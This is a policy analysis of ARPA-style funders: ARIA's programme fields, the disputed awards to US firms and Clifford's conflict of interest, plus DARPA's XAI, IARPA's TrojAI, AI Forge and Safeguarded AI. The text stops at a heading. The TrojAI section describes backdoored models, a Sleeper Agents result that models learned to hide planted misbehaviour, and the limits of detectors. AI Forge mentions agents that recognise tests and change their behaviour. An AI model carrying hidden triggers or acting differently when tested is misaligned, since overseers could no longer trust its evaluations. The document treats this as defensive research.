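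The exemption spares a small staff a lot of paperwork and may make officials franker about failure. It also blocks the kind of request that gave Ebrahimi and colleagues their data on DARPA. ARIA publishes the names of those it funds, so a researcher could repeat part of that study. Seeing rejected proposals or internal assessments would require ARIA's cooperation. ARPA-E gave Goldstein and Kearney such access, and ARIA could do the same without giving up the exemption.

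### From broad fields to programmes

ARIA hires its programme managers, whom it calls programme directors, in groups. Applications for the third group opened on 17 August 2026, with a deadline of 28 September. The recruits will start in May 2027, about seven months after the deadline, and will then have to develop a programme before any team gets money. Venture Café Edinburgh's *High Risk, High Reward* (2026), the listing for a recruitment event that ARIA sponsored, says that each director designs and leads a multi-year programme with a budget of about £50 million. This is larger than the $30 million an ARPA-E manager might have.

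Each programme belongs to a broad field that ARIA calls an "opportunity space". In August 2026 the agency merged its 14 fields into seven, according to The Sociable's *UK ARIA announces 7 research opportunities to hack humans, nature & climate* (2026). The seven are Programmable Physiology, Scalable Neural Interfaces, Adaptive Machines, Nature-Inspired Computation, Abundant Manufacturing, Resilient Climate and Ecosystems, and Trust Everything, Everywhere.

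Kathleen Fisher, who succeeded Ilan Gur as ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, said the agency had noticed patterns across its old fields and was bringing those fields together. For example, the new field Programmable Physiology combines one on the immune system with one on how the body produces and uses energy. Another new field, Trust Everything, Everywhere, absorbed Mathematics for Safe AI, the field that contains ARIA's main AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI.

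Fisher had been a programme manager at DARPA, where she led a programme on software that resists hackers. In 2017 the Pentagon staged a cyberattack on an unmanned helicopter in flight, and the programme's software stopped the attack. She said that if she were joining ARIA as a programme director, she would choose Trust Everything, Everywhere because it covers her expertise.

Her comment suggests that ARIA's leaders name the fields and a new director looks for a programme within one. The leaders therefore have more say than in an agency where managers bring their own subjects, but less than they had in DARPA's old computing office. The fields are wide enough that a good candidate could probably fit most ideas into one of them. The merger may also make related work easier to combine but each field harder to define. A field that includes secure communication between brains, methods of authenticating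 biological samples and mathematical guarantees for AI gives a director little guidance on what to do first.

### Money for American firms

ARIA's freedom to choose became the subject of a public dispute in 2026. In *Dominic Cummings' "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, a joint investigation by Democracy for Sale and the Guardian, Amin and Wichers found that £52 million of the £400 million the agency had allocated over two years (13%) had gone to nine companies based in the United States and three British companies with American headquarters, which had set up in Britain very shortly before winning their awards. They name six recipients, which together received about £43 million.

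| Recipient | Award | Work or business | Presence in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar VC | £10.9 million | Fellowships for AI researchers | Registered a subsidiary one day before the award |
| Rain Neuromorphics | Almost £9 million | Energy-efficient AI | None reported |
| Fifty Years | £7 million | Teaching scientists to start companies | Set up a team of 12 |
| Normal Computing | £6 million | AI company | Set up a British arm three weeks before its contract began |
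| Venture Café | £5.4 million | Networking events | Set up a British arm on the day of the award |
| Motif Neurotech | £5 million | Wearable device for mental health | Set up a subsidiary because of the award |

The suspicious-looking dates have an innocent explanation in at least one case. Normal Computing said that ARIA's contract required it to establish itself in Britain, so a company that sets up a British arm just before an award may be meeting that condition. By the companies' own figures, Normal Computing had invested about one and a half times the value of its award in Britain, and more than half of Motif's money was going to Mint Neuro, a British start-up.

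ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams based in Britain, and that it funds foreign organisations to bring their skills into the country, with contracts to ensure that Britain benefits. The 80% and the 13% can both be right, but they may not measure the same thing. A newly registered British arm of an American company could count as British in one figure and American in the other.

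Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, said it was unclear how funding American venture capital and technology firms met ARIA's legal duty to benefit Britain. By her account, ARIA can meet that duty through economic growth, scientific innovation or a better quality of life. ARIA could justify almost any competent project on one of these grounds. A stronger question is whether a British team could have done the work just as well, but nobody outside ARIA can answer it without seeing the proposals it rejected.

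The answer may also differ between awards. An American company might be the only one with a certain kind of chip, but courses on starting a company are less rare. Fifty Years will teach 50 people at a time, twice a year for three years, which comes to 300 places at about £23,000 each. Fifty Years said it had funded two companies formed through the course and that graduates had raised £7 million, but it did not say how much they would have raised without the course.

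Rain, whose investors include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, received its award in October 2024. The New York Post reported in 2025 that Rain was looking for emergency finance. ARIA has since closed one of Rain's two contracts, and Amin and Wichers could not establish whether the company was still trading. ARIA can reasonably say that stopping a project is part of the model, but if Rain ran out of money before it could test its technology, ARIA would learn little about whether the idea works. By the Good Science Project's distinction, that would be execution risk, which a funder should try to avoid.

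The dispute also raises the question of what taxpayers get when a project succeeds. ARIA does not normally take shares or intellectual property rights in the companies it funds. Amin and Wichers understand that it charges a royalty on inventions sold outside Britain, though they could not find out how this works. In *UK could be left on sidelines of global tech race*, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticises the country's main research funder, UK Research and Innovation, for being too cautious about taking stakes in companies. ARIA's approach seems open to the same criticism. Taking shares would give taxpayers a return on the rare great successes, which should produce most of a high-risk funder's value. But it might put off companies that can raise money elsewhere, and tempt programme directors to favour profitable projects over those that advance a field.

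### Answering to Parliament

Most freedom of information requests to ARIA are ruled out, so Parliament does much of the questioning. Gur and ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, gave evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in November 2024. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned both men in September 2025, which was that committee's first chance to hear from the agency.

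ARIA's "activation partners" are outside organisations that it pays for work such as training founders and introducing scientists to investors. When Fisher appeared before the Lords committee on 8 September 2026, Paul Drayson, a former science minister, asked her why most of these partners were American. Fisher said the benefits of working with American organisations outweighed the risks, according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). She also said that keeping science companies in Britain was "not only Aria's responsibility".

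Fisher is right that a research funder cannot by itself stop a successful company from moving abroad. Her answer is less convincing on the partners, since ARIA could have chosen others. ARIA may have had good reasons for its choice, such as American venture capitalists' greater experience of building companies from risky research. But partners with ties to American investors may also make the companies more likely to leave.

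Two days before the hearing, Clifford had decided to resign because he was taking a job at the AI company Anthropic. The science minister set out the sequence in a letter to Onwurah (McDonald, 2026). Officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed in August that he could stay as chair if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit Anthropic. His new job became public on 2 September, and Onwurah wrote to the government two days later. Clifford stepped down on 6 September, saying that he did not want the job to distract from ARIA's work.

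Clifford remains chair until 6 November while the government looks for a successor. Until then, ARIA may not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and it must report to the department every two weeks on how it is applying the conditions. He must also stay out of decisions about the wider AI sector that could give Anthropic a "disproportionate benefit".

The ban on partnerships is easy to check, but the condition about the wider sector is harder to apply because ARIA funds a lot of AI research that could help any AI company. If a project made AI chips cheaper to run, Anthropic and its competitors would all gain, and someone would have to judge whether Anthropic's benefit was disproportionate.

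ARPA-style agencies can expect more cases like this one, because they recruit people who move easily between research, business and government. When a programme manager at ARPA-E has a conflict of interest over a proposal, a colleague takes it over. That works for one proposal, but a chair whose new employer has an interest in a whole field would have to withdraw from much of the job.

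## Explainable AI and TrojAI: American programmes on AI safety problems

Two American agencies had put programme managers in charge of problems close to alignment before ARIA opened. DARPA's Explainable AI programme, or XAI, ran from 2017 to 2021 and tried to build AI systems that could give reasons their users would understand. The TrojAI programme at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, looked for hidden behaviour that someone had planted in a trained model. Its research teams worked from 2020 to the end of 2024.

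Both problems matter for alignment, because developers need to know why a model acts as it does and whether a model that passes its tests will behave the same way afterwards. But targets were much easier to set for TrojAI, because its testers knew which models contained a trojan and could mark every answer right or wrong. XAI had no set of correct explanations to mark against.

### How DARPA set up Explainable AI

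David Gunning created XAI during his third spell as a DARPA programme manager. One of his earlier programmes had produced the technology behind Apple's assistant Siri. In their retrospective, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) write that DARPA began planning XAI in 2015, spent a year consulting researchers and called for proposals in August 2016. Work started in May 2017. All four authors had managed, evaluated or advised the programme, so this is an insider's account.

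Early AI systems reasoned in explicit logical steps, which they could display to users. Neural networks worked far better but produced no record of such steps. In a 2017 update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning listed what users should be able to find out, including why an AI system did something, when it would fail and how to correct it.

DARPA divided the work into three technical areas. Eleven teams built explainable systems, one team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. Some of the eleven teams tried to make models simple enough to follow. Others trained neural networks to produce an explanation along with each answer, or built a simpler model that approximated an opaque one.

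The teams were to demonstrate their methods on problems of their own choosing for the first 18 months, then have them tested on common problems for the next 30. The forum post *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI* quotes the two kinds of problem in the original call: classifying events in multimedia data and controlling an autonomous system through simulated missions.

DARPA dropped the common problems because, according to Gunning and colleagues, it soon became clear that the programme would learn more by trying many approaches in many fields. That may be right, but without common problems nobody could compare the eleven teams directly, and a manager who wanted to move money from the weakest approach to the strongest had less evidence for the decision.

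### What counts as a good explanation

The teams tested their explanations on about 12,700 people. Researchers guided roughly 1,900 of them through the experiment, and roughly 10,800 did it alone, many of them online.

Judging an AI system's explanations by how much they increase users' trust can reward the wrong ones. Suppose the system is right in 80 cases out of 100. One kind of explanation persuades the user to accept every answer, so she gets 80 right. Another helps her notice and correct ten of the 20 errors, so she gets 90 right, although she trusts the system less. A funder with a target for trust would pick the first kind. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha therefore set the goal as systems that users can understand and *appropriately* trust.

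Appropriate trust is harder to quantify because it depends on the task and on who is asking. Gunning and colleagues point out that a doctor would explain the same diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board.

The evaluators, led by Eric Vorm, produced a system for scoring the design of each user study, including its task, participants and analysis. This system helped make the evidence sound, but it could not serve as a target for the explanations, because a team could earn full marks for a careful study which found that its explanations didn't help.

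The psychology team also fell short of DARPA's original brief, which was to turn theories of explanation into a computational model and check that model against the other teams' results. This proved too ambitious, so the team instead produced descriptive models, which the evaluators used when designing their studies.

### What XAI left behind

DARPA had assumed that more explainable systems would be less accurate. Some teams found that they were more accurate, apparently because training a system to explain its answers gave it extra information to learn from. Gunning and colleagues don't claim that this always happens. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, found that users trusted a system more if it could also take their advice.

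The programme published its code, papers and lessons in a public toolkit, as DARPA had promised in the original call. Gunning and colleagues also credit the programme with stimulating research elsewhere. It probably did, but several methods for explaining neural networks had appeared by 2015, so the field would have grown somewhat without DARPA.

The retrospective, published in November 2021, described the "AI apocalypse" as having faded to "a distant curiosity". OpenAI released ChatGPT a year later. XAI's four-year plan finished before most people had used a large language model, but its questions apply to these models too.

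Those questions are still open. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for applicants to a new programme, says that many current methods show that some feature of the input mattered but not what inside the model caused the decision. The methods also depend on experts analysing each case, and automating them could produce fluent but false explanations. Measurement also remains a problem. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, summarising a 2025 research seminar on evaluating explanations, list standardised metrics among the field's needs.

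### TrojAI's test rounds

A model with a trojan works normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a system for distinguishing soldiers from civilians that someone has trained to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. Ordinary testing would miss this unless a tester happened to include the patch.

Alignment researchers worry about a similar failure that nobody planted, in which a model behaves well during testing and differently later. Experiments with planted triggers can show how hard such behaviour is to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and others trained language models to misbehave under certain conditions and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the misbehaviour. Training against it sometimes taught the models to hide it better.

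IARPA first planned for the programme to last about 24 months and cover only image classifiers, according to the draft call described in Nextgov's *IARPA Is Trying Keep Adversaries From Corrupting AI Tools* (2018). The detectors would have to scan roughly 1,000 AI systems a day without human help and meet accuracy standards that rose with each phase.

IARPA then organised the work as a series of public test rounds, which the programme's manager, researchers and testers describe in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). For each round, the testers trained a large set of models and planted trojans in about half. They released some of the models for practice and kept the rest secret. Teams submitted their detectors as finished software, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them on the secret models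 and posted the scores online. Teams from outside the programme could also enter.

This design prevented a team from choosing an easy problem or inspecting the secret models by hand. But teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, so they might gradually tune their software to the test. In many rounds, NIST kept another set of models to check for this.

By the end of 2024 the testers had built 19,264 models in 27 sets. The early rounds used image classifiers. Later ones added text analysis, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and finally large language models.

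The teams settled on two main ways of finding trojans. One is to look for statistical oddities in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other is to work backwards to find an input that makes the model misbehave. Looking at the weights is faster but works less well on large models, and working backwards needs much more computing power.

### Choosing a score

At first, each detector had to give the probability that a model contained a trojan, and NIST scored the answers by cross-entropy, a measure on which lower is better. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. For example, a detector that gave every model with a trojan a probability of 60% and every clean model 40% would score 0.51, even though it never confused the two groups. A detector that was 99% confident every time and wrong about one model in ten would score better, at 0.47. Capping its confidence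 at 90% would improve its score to 0.33, although it would still be wrong about the same models.

Teams noticed this and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities. The testers eventually switched their main measure to the "area under the curve" (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen model with a trojan a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, while the cautious detector would now score 1 because it separates the two kinds of model perfectly.

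One team, from the International Computer Science Institute, reported both measures for seven consecutive rounds of its weight-based method.

| Task | AUC (higher is better) | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Game-playing agents, first round | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Text analysis | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Game-playing agents, second round | 0.95 | 0.23 |
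| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | 0.97 |

Most of these scores are high, but the method did much worse on the third malware round than on the other two. Its cross-entropy there was worse than the 0.69 that a detector would get by answering 50% every time. Reese and colleagues found more generally that detectors built for one kind of AI often failed on another, and that many detectors were sensitive to details such as how the testers had trained the models.

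### What a high score leaves out

A detector with a good AUC may still be unusable, partly because trojans are presumably rare in practice, whereas about half of TrojAI's models had them. Suppose a detector scans 1,000 models a day, as the draft call required, and one contains a trojan. If the detector catches 95% of trojans and wrongly flags 5% of clean models, it will raise about 50 false alarms each day.

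The definition of a trojan also caused problems. Models can learn false shortcuts without any sabotage, for example by associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit them. Detectors often flagged models with no planted trojan because of such flaws. TrojAI counted those alarms as errors, but someone deciding whether to use a model may care more about whether it has a weakness than about who caused it.

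The testers' choice of models also made detection easier. In the first language-model round, every planted trigger had to work more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams achieved a perfect AUC. When the testers later ran these detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, with the worst close to random guessing. Detectors held up better in an earlier question-answering round, typically losing less than 0.05 in AUC on a similar test. Less reliable triggers still matter because even one that works only sometimes can do harm in a system that handles thousands of requests.

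The perfect scores came from only 12 secret models. If six had trojans, a detector that ranked the models at random would have a 1 in 924 chance of a perfect score, so luck is unlikely to explain all four. But with so few models, a detector that was only fairly good could also have got a perfect score, and this round had no extra set of models to check for tuning.

### Keeping up with language models

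TrojAI's first image round opened in June 2020, the month OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. The testers needed models they could alter, and according to Reese and colleagues, work on large language models could start only after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. The first round using large language models is dated April 2024. It had 24 models, compared with 1,200 in the first image round, because even small language models took a lot of computing power to train.

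IARPA originally planned TrojAI to last two years, but extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of AI and to work on repairing models, since discarding an expensive model because it might contain a trojan is often impractical. The extension allowed the programme to include language models, though only near the end and only up to 9 billion parameters (the weights in a model). Reese and colleagues say that models have since grown to tens and hundreds of billions of parameters, faster than the defences have improved.

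The testers scored each repair by multiplying the share of the trigger's effect that it removed by the share of the model's general ability that it preserved. A repair that cuts a trigger's success rate from 100% to 10% and preserves 95% of the model's ability scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. A score of 0.5 could mean that the repair did no damage but left the trigger working half the time, or that it removed the trigger completely but halved the model's ability.

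The final report reproduces results for language models in which the best of seven entries scored 0.52. An entry with the same name as NIST's example software came third with 0.45. If that was the organisers' baseline, the best team improved on it only slightly. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem and say that large language models have made the older detection methods obsolete.

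DARPA takes a similar view in 2026. Its officials think it is probably impossible to guarantee that the vast amounts of internet text used to train large models are clean, so they want methods that limit the damage from undetected bad data.

Reese told SIGNAL Media, in *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, that the teams had produced more than 150 publications and that outside researchers were using the test models. He hoped that some organisation would certify the safety of AI models before deployment. The government still publishes the test models, along with thousands of leftover models that the Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* warns may be of poor quality. The test models may be TrojAI's most lasting product, because researchers can try new detectors on them even after the original ones are out of date.

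### When the programme managers left

Both programmes changed managers. Gunning left XAI in 2019, about halfway through, and Matt Turek, the former Kitware employee in Ebrahimi and colleagues' study of DARPA, took over. Jeff Alstott managed TrojAI when the Army Research Office issued its call for proposals in 2019, and Kristopher Reese was in charge by the end.

Neither programme's final account mentions any disruption from changes of manager, which fits the National Academies' finding that ARPA-E's projects did not suffer when their managers changed. But the managers helped write both accounts and had little reason to dwell on a bad handover. The evaluators may have provided continuity, since the Naval Research Laboratory and NIST stayed when the managers left. A public leaderboard also gives a new manager a record of what every team has achieved, which XAI's varied user studies could not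 provide.

Neither case shows whether a new manager would have stopped a programme that its founder had got wrong. XAI dropped its common tests and TrojAI added work on repair, but both programmes kept their original aims.

### AI Forge and the work that follows

Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that other DARPA and IARPA programmes would continue TrojAI's work, but did not name them. AI Forge, a current programme that DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, addresses some of the same problems. The government's 2025 AI plan had called for a programme of this kind. According to its June 2026 guide for applicants, AI Forge invites university-led teams to propose short, fast-moving projects and offers them access to the most advanced models and the computing power to study them.

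AI Forge has three aims, each with five research challenges:

- Interpretability, or understanding why a model acts as it does. One challenge is to trace a failure back through a long series of actions when investigators can't see inside the model.
- Control, or making a system reliably do what people intend. DARPA wants models that recognise when they are unsure and stop to ask for guidance, and secure enclosures for AI agents that may not be trustworthy.
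- Robustness against deliberate attack, which includes living with corrupted training data and defending groups of agents when an attacker has taken over some of them.

These overlap heavily with alignment research, but their purpose is military. DARPA wants systems that can act faster than people can supervise them, and argues that companies neglect the resulting problems because solving them brings no quick profit. One challenge concerns systems that keep learning while in use, and the guide assumes that the military benefits outweigh the risks. An alignment researcher might want to question that assumption before working on the defences.

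DARPA also departed from the usual ARPA model in how it chose the challenges. It chose them partly at a workshop in January 2026, where eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies reached a consensus. Their agreement makes it more likely that someone will use the results, but it may leave out unusual ideas that a single programme manager would have backed.

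DARPA plans to update the challenges every six months, which should help it avoid being overtaken as XAI and TrojAI were. The guide sets no numerical targets. Three of its 15 challenges are about measurement, including how to test an agent that may recognise the test and change its behaviour.

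## Safeguarded AI: the model applied to AI safety in Britain

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million ARIA programme that aimed to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. Its first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad" and co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin. He published his plan in February 2024. In November 2025 he cancelled the part that would have trained the AI systems, and in 2026 his successor shifted the programme's focus towards cybersecurity.

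### The gatekeeper

Developers mostly judge whether an AI model is safe by testing it with a fixed set of questions or by asking skilled people to try to make it misbehave. Suppose a developer asks 3,000 questions of one kind and gets no unsafe answers. She can be fairly confident that the model answers fewer than one in 1,000 such questions unsafely, but she has learned little about other kinds of question. Users will also build the model into larger systems that call it repeatedly, in ways nobody tested.

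Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, proposes a guarantee that covers every situation within a defined range. A "gatekeeper", itself built from AI tools, would let another AI system act only after a proof that the risk is below an agreed limit. This takes three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically the part of the world the system will affect
- a specification, which defines harm and sets how likely it may be
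- a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

One of Dalrymple's examples is balancing an electricity grid. Suppose an AI controller decides how much spare generating capacity to keep ready for the next half-hour. In the world model, demand will rise by at most 1 gigawatt, wind power will fall by at most 2 gigawatts, and the grid's one large power station has a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing. The specification requires the chance of a shortage to be below 1 in 10,000.

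If the controller keeps 3 gigawatts ready, the proof is short. The largest rise in demand and the largest fall in wind together use up exactly 3 gigawatts, so a shortage can happen only if the power station fails too. The chance of that is 1 in 20,000, so the gatekeeper lets the controller go ahead. If the controller tries to save money by keeping only 2 gigawatts ready, demand and wind alone could cause a shortage, so no valid proof exists and the gatekeeper refuses.

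A real grid is far more complicated, and finding a proof could be very hard, but checking one is much easier. Few people could quickly work out which two numbers multiply to make 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 times 97 equals 8,051. Dalrymple wanted powerful AI systems to search for proofs and a small, simple program to check them, so that nobody would have to trust the AI that found them.

AI would also help experts write the world model and the specification. No simple program can check whether these are right, so Dalrymple planned to limit the AI assistants to roughly human ability and have people review every change. The system that ran the grid could be much more capable than any person, because it would have to pass the gatekeeper's check.

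### What if the world model is wrong?

A proof shows only that the system is safe in the world the model describes. If a storm cuts wind power by 2.5 gigawatts, the proof in the example is still valid, but there may still be a blackout. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) therefore includes the match between the verified model and the real system among the factors that determine how good a proof is as evidence of safety.

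The specification can also be wrong. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per half-hour is looser than it sounds, because a year has 17,520 half-hours. If the risk were at that limit in every one of them, the chance of at least one shortage in a year would be about 83%.

Dalrymple and his co-authors reply in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that a world model can be incomplete as long as it covers the effects that matter to the specification and, where possible, allows for more than the modellers expect. On the grid, the modellers could assume that wind power might fall by 3 gigawatts. The controller would then need 4 gigawatts ready, and the guarantee would still hold in the storm. But the extra gigawatt costs money, and if the modellers tried to allow for everything, no action would pass verification.

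Dalrymple also wanted software to keep checking the world model after deployment by comparing it with incoming data and warning operators when the two diverged. One design he cites adds a backup controller. Before each action, a checker must confirm that the backup could still return the system to safety afterwards. If it cannot confirm this in time, the backup takes over. This helps with errors that build up slowly, but the checker also relies on a world model.

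These replies are strongest where scientists understand the system and can put a limit on their own errors. Dalrymple therefore looked for applications that experts already understood, that were not too sensitive to small changes, and that people already handled by some slower or more expensive method, so the results could be compared with it. The replies are much weaker for a chatbot that talks to millions of people, because nobody can model everything those people might do as a result.

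*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) raises a more theoretical objection, presenting an impossibility theorem for gatekeeping AI agents. The kind of limit its title describes affects how useful a gatekeeper would be more than whether the systems it approves are safe, because refusing some safe programs does not mean approving unsafe ones.

### From a power grid to an international agreement

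Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade scientists, and eventually the companies and governments developing AI, to use the most advanced systems only with guarantees of this kind. He also hoped that systems with these guarantees would in time defend people against dangerous AI built by others, making it safe to use superhuman AI more freely.

Any developer that accepted these limits could lose ground to one that didn't. Dalrymple modelled this as a game and found that developers could all have reason to keep to an agreement if the wait was short enough and the restricted systems earned enough in the meantime. The rough thresholds in his thesis are a wait of less than 15 years and earnings of more than 5% of the value that unrestricted AI could produce.

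He designed each of the programme's three technical areas to answer a different sceptic. The first would show that people can specify safety in the real world. The second would train AI systems that met such specifications and still performed better than existing ones. The third would get an organisation to use one of these systems.

| Original technical area | Planned work | Money and teams | What happened |
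|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaffolding | Languages for world models and specifications, a proof checker, and software for people to use them | £3.5 million for theory; £14.2 million for the software | Expanded |
| 2. Machine learning | AI that helps build world models, finds proofs and trains controllers that are easy to verify | £18 million for one non-profit organisation | Cancelled in November 2025 |
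| 3. Applications | Working systems in critical industries | Nine teams in the first phase | Second phase dropped; money redirected to cybersecurity |

At the launch, ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the cost of balancing Britain's grid in 2022/3 at £7 billion. A 1% saving would be worth £70 million a year, more than the programme's four-year budget.

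ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* awards page lists 22 theory projects, most of them in Britain. If they shared the full £3.5 million, they received an average of about £160,000 each. Together they were to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages the other teams would use. Dalrymple expected the theorists to change problems every quarter or even every month, and planned to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work. This approach suits theory better than ARPA-E's dated milestones do, but theorists could build extensively on one another's work without producing anything an engineer can use.

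The software teams faced a stricter test. Their projects were to last 27 or 30 months, with a decision after the first 12 on whether to continue, according to *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the call. ARIA also invited economists, lawyers and other social scientists to study who should decide what level of risk is acceptable.

Dalrymple had intended to open the applications call last, but in response to comments he had requested on his plan, he moved it forward so that people who knew an industry could tell the other teams what they needed. The nine teams that ARIA chose, described in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), began work before much of the software they might use existed.

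### Cancelling the £18 million award

The machine-learning award, at £18 million, was the largest in the original plan. Dalrymple wanted one institution to do the work under tight security, because the methods could also help people misuse AI. ARIA funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals and intended to give the award to one of them.

In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said that every leading AI model over the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He said that measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, showed the same pattern across the last four or five models. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the skills that the £18 million was supposed to pay for, without ARIA's help.

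Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably select none of the applicants. He still assumed that he had to finish the selection, because applications were about to close. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed. They then called Ilan Gur, ARIA's chief executive at the time, who approved the idea immediately.

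ARIA gives its directors a lot of freedom, but Dalrymple had not thought of using it this way until a senior colleague suggested it. An agency that wants its directors to stop things may have to remind them that they can.

ARIA kept the whole £18 million because it stopped before making the award, whereas ARPA-E had already spent part of the money for the projects it cancelled. But the applicants had put months into proposals that ARIA would never judge, and good teams may be less willing to apply to a funder that might withdraw a call at the last moment.

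The forecast behind the decision was plausible for some of the planned work and less so for the rest. The METR results that ARIA published with the interview concern software tasks. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models better at programming and mathematics, so AI that finds proofs will probably arrive without public money. They have less reason to develop easily verified controllers, which the cancelled work also included. Dalrymple claimed only that "many" of the capabilities would appear by default, and the others may be the ones that most needed public funding.

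### A new director and a new thesis

ARIA next dropped the second phase of the industrial applications, though the nine first-phase projects could finish. On its programme page, ARIA gave the further reason that events had disproved an assumption in the original plan, that developers might not make the most dangerous AI openly available. Dalrymple had wanted to show companies a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot, but this would reduce the danger much less if anyone could get a similar model without the safeguards.

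Dalrymple then became an adviser to the programme, and Ammann replaced him as director. She had worked on it since before it began and, according to ARIA, had in effect been running it with him.

The second version of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), starts from a different problem, which is that AI agents can now write software much faster than people can check it. Ammann wants to build free, open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce software and prove that it meets its specification. The tools would store programs, world models and proofs together, and could require a valid proof before accepting a change. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, where a mistake could make a correct proof worthless.

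The £18 million went to these tools. ARIA also hopes that AI companies will use them to train their models, which has risks of its own. The programme now has two technical areas, tooling and applications, and will finish at the end of 2027.

Ammann also writes that international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to advanced AI, starting with computer security. Grids, supply chains and clinical trials are still possible uses, but they are no longer the first priority.

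### Why cybersecurity?

Defenders usually find and patch software flaws one at a time, and an attacker needs only one they missed. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, which used to run on private wires but now often connect over the internet.

The method had already protected software in Kathleen Fisher's DARPA programme, but it was too expensive for most uses. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years.

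AI may make verified code much cheaper to produce. In a benchmark of 12,504 specifications that ARIA cites, standard language models produced verified code for 82% of tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) gives an example from ordinary software. The team behind the proof language Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

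That property is easy to state, but writing down everything a secure firewall must and must not do is much harder. Ammann accepts that getting specifications right for real systems remains "genuinely hard". The independent essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* likewise concludes that better AI could remove many of the practical barriers to verification, but not all.

The move to software partly answers the objection about world models, because engineers can describe more exactly how a program behaves than how a national grid does. But even correct code can run on a faulty chip or pass through a compiler that introduces a flaw. The projects also leave out attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems or corrupt a supplier. ARIA cites an estimate that the attacks a proof could prevent account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

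ARIA therefore pays a separate "red team" to attack the results. Each project runs in eight-week cycles. The builders spend six weeks writing and verifying a component, the red team spends a week trying to break it, and the builders then study the results and agree the next target with ARIA. The red team can watch the builders throughout, so it knows more than most real attackers would. The first teams were due to start in September 2026 and finish by the end of November 2027, which leaves time for eight cycles.

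This schedule suits a field in which a target that was too hard in one cycle may be easy two cycles later. It also uses a lot of computing power. ARIA expects teams of two to four people to budget up to £200,000 per cycle for computing, or up to £1.6 million over eight cycles, out of awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million.

ARIA originally planned to spend £20 million on three to six teams of builders and one red team. By November 2026 it was backing eight projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has kept the call open for more proposals.

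A recent event supports the choice of field. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies took websites offline on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

### Results so far

Dalrymple originally aimed to demonstrate, in at least one industry, a system with guarantees that would outperform current practice and bring benefits worth billions of pounds if used more widely. The programme is unlikely to achieve this by the end of 2027 without the second phase of applications.

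On its programme page, ARIA highlights a team that works on the supply of medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test systems. This is useful preparation, but still far from an AI controller running a supply chain within a proven limit on risk.

ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that at least seven of the 22 theory projects had closed by September 2026, though some may have finished rather than failed. Whether the theory was worth paying for depends on whether the software teams can build on it. ARIA invited the cybersecurity teams to use any tools they could find, so they do not have to wait for the software teams.

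### A quick correction or an abandoned aim?

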